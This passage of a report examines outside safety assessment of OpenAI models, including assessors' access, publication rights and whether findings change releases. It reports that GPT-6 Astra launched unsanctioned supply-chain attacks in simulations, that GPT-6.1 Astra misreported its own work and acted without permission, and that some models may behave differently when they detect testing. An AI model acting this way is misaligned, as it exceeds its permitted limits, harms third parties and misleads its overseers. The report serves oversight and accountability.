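| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
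| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI has said that the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to staff, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and calls the partners credible. No published account shows network members or the institutes receiving this much inside information from OpenAI.

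OpenAI still controls the limits of that access. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may ask to see more as it works, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full findings, so people above the company's management will see them even if the public doesn't. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and cannot replace an outside regulator.

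Conflict-of-interest arrangements differ between assessors. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve individual staff members and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems. OpenAI's general rules also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone moves between a company and the body that checks it.

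Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire showed some independence by refusing, but it is still assessing a company that recently wanted to buy it.

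*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked assessors in September for time to fix problems before they published. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms say that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to vouch for something, Apollo may say so.

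Critics say all this falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

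The pilot is also short by the standard of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks or four months may be enough to examine one training run or one set of tests, but not to follow a company that keeps training new models. Transluce and OpenAI do, however, plan a fuller assessment for early 2027.

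The White House Accord on Super Intelligence puts some outside pressure on OpenAI to continue. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and five other companies signed this set of voluntary commitments on 29 September. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. OpenAI has presented the embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments, but it is unclear whether any of the four organisations will count as its auditor.

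## Who decides what is published, and what follows from the findings

OpenAI decides whether to publish, delay or withhold the network's findings, and whether to change or stop a release in response to them. It has less control over what the government institutes publish, though the extent of that control is partly secret. OpenAI alone decides whether a release goes ahead, even when the institutes have tested the model.

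### What network members may disclose

Members of the network test models under a non-disclosure agreement. In its call for applications, OpenAI warned them that their work might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Membership doesn't stop them from publishing their own research, but the call gave them no right to publish what they find for OpenAI and no procedure to follow if they think the company has played down a result.

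OpenAI chooses which findings go into a system card. It told applicants that it had "historically published many of our red teaming findings" in system cards and blog posts, and some of these were unflattering. The o1 card, for instance, gave four reasons why members sometimes preferred the older model. But outsiders don't know how many findings there were in total, so they can't tell what share was published. If OpenAI left out a problem that members had found, readers would not know, and the members could not tell them.

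The network's agreement is not public. The closest guide is a set of contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, which apply to third-party assessors. One requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. The confidential material includes the outputs of any model or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the assessor wants to publish. Another, looser excerpt lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from generally available versions.

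Under the stricter terms, an assessor who found something alarming in an early snapshot would need OpenAI's permission to describe it, even after OpenAI had released a later version. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. After such reviews, METR and Irregular published reports on GPT-5, and Apollo Research published one on o1. But the approval clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

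In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of several publication arrangements had applied to their outside evaluators. The freest lets evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is released. In one of the most restrictive, the company reviews the report and then publishes it. The network guarantees its members even less, because OpenAI does not have to publish a separate report of their work.

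### The unpublished memorandum

The US institute's rights to publish are harder to determine because the terms are secret. In August 2024 a NIST spokesperson declined to release the memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. OpenAI's memorandum still appears to be unpublished. When NIST announced the renegotiated agreements in May 2026, it summarised their purpose but did not publish their text.

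Parts of such a document may well be sensitive, such as launch dates or how government staff connect to an unreleased model, but the clauses on publication seem unlikely to reveal trade secrets. Without seeing those clauses, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI can review a draft report, ask for cuts or veto it, or whether the institute has kept quiet about a test by choice or because the agreement requires it.

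### What happened with o1

US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their initial findings on o1, for example, before the model's release. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card that left those findings out. The institutes published their own report on 18 December, 13 days after the public began using the model.

OpenAI's practice is to report outside assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which developers describe their safety work. The entry names both institutes as partners, but its examples of findings included in the o1 card come from Apollo and METR. The institutes' hacking results were surely relevant, since the card rated o1's cyber risk, but they may not have been ready because the institutes had little time with the model.

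The joint report also leaves out the UK institute's biology results, probably for security reasons. A detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology would show an attacker what to ask it. Publishing the questions would also spoil them for later tests.

These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but weaker reasons to withhold an overall score, or even a sentence on whether o1 did better than earlier models. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The institutes published two different figures for one of o1's hacking scores, so anyone can see the discrepancy, but only people with access to the British biology results could correct a similar error there. A government could partly address this problem by having outside experts with security clearance review the unpublished work and publish their opinion.

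### What the institutes have published since

The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including tests of models already on the market. NIST did not list them or say how many the institute had published. The public can read the o1 report, but it is unclear how many of the other evaluations concerned American models or whether they found anything serious. The institute also has aims besides publication. NIST says the agreements help the government understand what AI can do, and officials can act on a classified result without announcing it.

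The UK institute has been more open about OpenAI's recent models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute published its cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5. It followed them with two reports on the GPT-6 family in autumn 2026. As with o1, these came out after OpenAI published its system card.

| Model | OpenAI's system card | Institute's report | Gap |
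|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 (joint) | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (UK) | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 (UK) | 14 days |

The AI Security Institute's September report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), describes attacks that nobody had asked for. Before the model's release, the UK institute tested whether it would stay within the bounds of difficult hacking exercises. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated all the computers and websites, so nothing real was at risk.

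In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs rely on, in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented people to submit it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, stating more plainly what was off limits cut attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

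The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such actions in the public version. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected that the setting was simulated. That would make the result less worrying, but perhaps not by much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports real incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

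Unlike the o1 card, this one included the UK findings from the day of release. OpenAI reported attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. The first rate, 12%, is well below the 29.2% that the institute published later. The reason is unclear, but the institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so it may have changed the scenarios or how it counted attacks.

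OpenAI's overview described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", but its section on the UK tests did not compare Astra with earlier models. One of OpenAI's own tests supported the description. The company gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In the UK institute's test for much the same fault, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

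Both results could be right. OpenAI acknowledged that its test involved only two planted services and gave limited evidence about other situations, and the UK test depended on a simulation that Astra may have recognized as one. But readers of only OpenAI's section on the UK tests would not have learned that Astra had ranked behind its predecessor in an outside test. The institute may not have finished that comparison by 3 September. The public learned of the result because the institute could publish its own report, which a member of the network could not have done.

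The AI Security Institute's December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers a harder test of skill. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its design reviewed for security, and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

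Thesis9 also gives three reasons for caution: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out two weeks before this report, and it is unclear whether the institute did its testing before the release. The findings were still useful after the release because organisations other than OpenAI can act on them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. Those organisations could hardly do so if the findings had gone to OpenAI in a confidential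 report.

### OpenAI's principles for assessors

On 22 September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra but before the UK report on it, OpenAI published its view of how outside assessment should work. The document sets out four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads the company's work with external safety experts.

Much of it concerns "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, built from specific claims that evidence can test. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works inside. This gives assessors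 more to judge than the founding call gave the network's members, who were to probe models and report back.

The principles give developers time to fix problems before assessors make them public, and let developers request redactions. Security researchers have long worked in a similar way, and this is clearly sensible for some findings. If an assessor discovers a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, publishing it before the developer has blocked it would put people in danger.

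The argument for delaying publication is weaker for faults that have no quick fix. If a model tends to mislead its users about what it has done, an early report gives attackers little help, while a delay leaves users trusting the model more than they should. A waiting period also needs a fixed end, or a developer could put off publication by repeatedly saying the fix was nearly ready. If an assessor would lose future access by refusing a request for redactions, the request is in effect a requirement.

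These objections apply to any scheme in which the company being assessed helps write the rules, including the embedded assessments that followed in November.

### Whether findings change a release

Neither the network nor the institutes can block an OpenAI release. NIST calls the changes that result from the US institute's work "voluntary product improvements".

Outside findings have led to smaller changes. The US institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent, then red-teamed the released version and found new vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. The summary also credits outside evaluators with helping OpenAI find and fix security flaws in its agents. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, third-party assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous a modified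 version could become. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their comments and explained why it rejected others.

Outside results that delayed a launch are much harder to find. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its own scale. It reached that view through internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside testing expanded because of the slowdown and did not cause it.

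On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

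The UK institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and the faults were similar in that both models went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had known of the British findings since at least 3 September. Those findings may have made its staff look harder for this behaviour in the next model, but that is speculation. The published accounts credit OpenAI's own researchers and do not mention either institute or the network.

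The release of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of how much influence a government finding has. In the UK institute's simulations, the model attacked outside software projects without permission. OpenAI reported this in the system card and released the model the same day. Releasing it may have been reasonable, because the public version has the filters that the institute had switched off, as well as new monitoring for misbehaviour. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the institute could only publish its evidence.

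On 29 September, OpenAI confirmed to the BBC that it had scrapped the rollout of GPT-6.1 (*OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026)). US Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the decision on social media that day. He added that without mandatory testing standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".
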